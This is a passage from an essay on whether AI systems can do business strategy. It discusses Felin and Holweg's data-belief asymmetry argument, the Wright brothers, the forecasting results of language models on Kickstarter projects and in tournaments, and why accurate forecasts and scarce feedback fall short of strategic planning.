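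Producing novelty is therefore a different ability from withstanding it. A program can produce novelty by choosing one good unfamiliar move, but to withstand it, the program has to cope with whatever unfamiliar position its opponent chooses. Self-play probably seldom reaches the positions used to beat KataGo, because a strong player has no reason to enter them against another strong player.

This is good evidence for the failure premise, since the weakness survived training meant to remove it and the rules of the game had not changed. Businesses and governments also have rivals who look for situations they handle badly.

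### Beliefs that go against the evidence

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, argue that strategy needs a kind of thinking that AI cannot do. Their argument has four steps:

1. A language model learns statistical associations from past text, so its output reflects what people already knew.
2. A system that learns from data matches its beliefs to the existing evidence.
3. New knowledge often begins with a belief that the evidence does not yet support, or even seems to contradict. Felin and Holweg call this a "data-belief asymmetry".
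4. People who hold such a belief work out a causal theory, which tells them what experiments to try. The experiments then produce the missing evidence.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly, and concluded that people could not either. Lord Kelvin declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a crash in 1896. Wilbur Wright still wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible", and he and his brother flew in 1903, nine weeks after Samuel Langley's aircraft failed in public.

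In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate among strategy scholars (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Felin writes that anything genuinely new in a causal or strategic sense is "out of distribution for AI systems trained on historical data". He expects that a language model trained on all the scientific text available in 1633 would reject Galileo's view that the Earth moves around the Sun.

But Galileo had published his case for that view in 1632, so it would have been in the training data. The thought experiment tests whether a model would support an unpopular theory it had read, which is easier than inventing one. An AI system has since gone against expert opinion by looking for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture and finding one.

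Two other participants in the debate replied to Felin. Felipe Csaszar pointed out that people, too, learn only from past experience, and argued that AI could find new strategies by searching far more combinations than people can. Karim Lakhani wrote that the Wrights had built on 30 years of research and failure by others.

### What the Wright brothers relied on

Felin and Holweg's own account of the Wrights supports Lakhani. The brothers asked the Smithsonian Institution for records of earlier attempts and studied the aircraft of George Cayley, Alphonse Pénaud and Octave Chanute. They watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. When Lilienthal's figures for lift turned out to be too high, they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift and drag of different wing shapes themselves.

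Much of the evidence also favored the Wrights. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before his fatal one. LeConte's weight limit came from animals, which have to power their flight with muscle, so it was weak evidence about a machine with an engine. The Wrights could therefore disagree with prominent scientists without ignoring the data. Someone who recognized that a wing could lift a person, even though no one had yet built a controllable powered aircraft, could reasonably have been optimistic.

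The wind tunnel was the brothers' checker, letting them test wings cheaply and safely before risking a full-sized aircraft, much as AlphaEvolve tests programs. An AI system with a wind tunnel could have carried out a similar search. The example does support the importance of deciding to start. The Wrights spent years and their own money on a problem that many experts thought hopeless, and they could not have used a wind tunnel to find out whether that was worthwhile.

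Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example because the unpopular belief turned out to be right. They also accept that it is hard to tell in advance whether such a belief is ahead of its time or a delusion. Measuring how well people can tell the difference would require counting the failures too.

Felin cites more systematic evidence from Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists. Those who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in companies resembling past successes. They became better at predicting familiar outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, very large successes. This is a real drawback of relying on past patterns, but the study concerns prediction tools that people used to choose investments. A language model that reasons about a new company may behave differently.

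### Predictions made before anyone knew the outcome

Language models' training data includes how famous companies fared, so asking the models to judge old business decisions is a poor test of their foresight. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this problem by using 30 technology projects that had launched on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, after the models' training ended and were still raising money. The team collected the predictions between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and registered them before the fundraising closed.

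Nineteen models read anonymous summaries of 30 projects, each about 500 words long and leaving out the amount raised so far, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. Each model compared every pair in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The team combined 346 managers' judgements of the same pairs into one ranking. Three investors who had MBA training or were studying for an MBA ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using technology.

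| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the result | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |

A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order, and random guessing gives about 0. The best model clearly beat the managers, but its lead over the best investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Csaszar and colleagues also compared the best of 19 models with the best of only three investors, which gave the models more chances to score well by luck. The study is still a draft, and a GPT-5 model wrote the summaries, which may have made them easier for other language models to use. But four GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on Gemini alone.

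Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of events. In February 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By July the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems on a par with superforecasters on a different set of questions. As Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains, this means the difference was too small to detect, which does not prove that they are equally good.

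Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5, 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants forecast events such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes results from these tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests of people against AI.

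The winning systems had to forecast new events, but most of these events were of a familiar kind. For example, polls can relate to results in a familiar way even when the election is new. AI can also gather far more evidence than a person has time for. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and followed Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travels.

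Forecasting also provides plenty of feedback. Developers can give a system only the information available before a past event, such as an election, and compare its forecast with the result. They can then change its instructions and run the same question again, whereas a person who knows the result cannot forget it and try again.

### Why a good forecast is not a plan

None of these tests required anyone to devise a strategy. The Kickstarter projects already existed, and the forecasters had no influence over them. A strategist has to think of possible actions and estimate the effects of each.

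The second task is harder than it looks, because an accurate forecast can lead to bad advice. Suppose half of all companies face weak demand and half face strong demand. Cutting prices raises every company's chance of growing by ten percentage points, but companies in trouble are more likely to do it:

| Demand | Share of companies that cut prices | Chance of growth without a cut | Chance of growth with a cut |
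|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Strong | 20% | 60% | 70% |

Of the companies that cut prices, 38% grow, compared with 52% of those that do not. These figures are accurate as forecasts, but a manager would be wrong to conclude from them that price cuts are harmful.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, about a year earlier, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts there thought AI had improved since then but still trailed the top superforecasters, and they were preparing a new test. Success on that test would still leave the problem of causes unsolved, as the price example shows.

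Csaszar reported in the debate that experienced investors rated a language model's business plans higher, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup programme. These ratings don't measure business results, though. In machine learning, AI-generated ideas for experiments were rated above human ideas as proposals but lost that lead when researchers carried them out.

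Simulations can score a series of decisions by their results. Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, tested 34 language models on a simulation in which a battery company must balance current profits against investment in a new technology. According to the project's website, *BBB Benchmark*, they disguised identifying terms so models would not recognize the exercise. Csaszar and colleagues report that language models outperformed human decision-makers in this kind of simulation. The task requires planning because each decision affects later ones, but the simulation's designers had already fixed the rules and the scoring.

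### What Go provides and strategy lacks

AlphaGo's developers could rely on fixed rules, a clear winner and as many repeat games as their computers could play. Outside games, the rules may change while a plan is under way, because a competitor can invent a product or a government can change the law. Success is also hard to define, because a decision that raises profits this year may weaken the company in ten years. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that feedback on strategic decisions is slow and noisy.

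The shortage of repeat attempts matters even if nothing else changes. Suppose one strategy succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%. A standard statistical test would need about 390 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company that made one such decision a year would need almost 800 years, while a Go program can play that many games against itself very quickly. The problem can be worse in government policy, because a country that introduces a vaccine mandate cannot also observe what would have happened without one.

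Part of the difficulty is therefore that feedback is scarce, as it would be even if every decision were of a familiar type. A supermarket chain deciding whether to enter a neighbouring country faces a well-known kind of problem, but it may make that decision only once and never learn whether another plan would have worked better. Human managers also get little feedback, which may help explain why they did so poorly on the Kickstarter projects. In an introduction to a collection of strategy papers, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

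Novelty causes a separate difficulty when past patterns become unreliable. KataGo's losses show this most clearly, because the rules and scoring stayed the same and only the positions were unusual. Bonelli's results suggest something similar about unusual companies. In real strategy, the two difficulties often occur together, because the most original plans have the fewest precedents.

A larger version of the Kickstarter tournament could help to separate them. Before the models made their predictions, researchers could score how closely each project resembled earlier ones. The models would get no feedback on any project, so if they did much worse on the least familiar projects than on equally hard but familiar ones, novelty would be the likely cause. Thirty projects are too few for that comparison, but new ones appear on Kickstarter every week.
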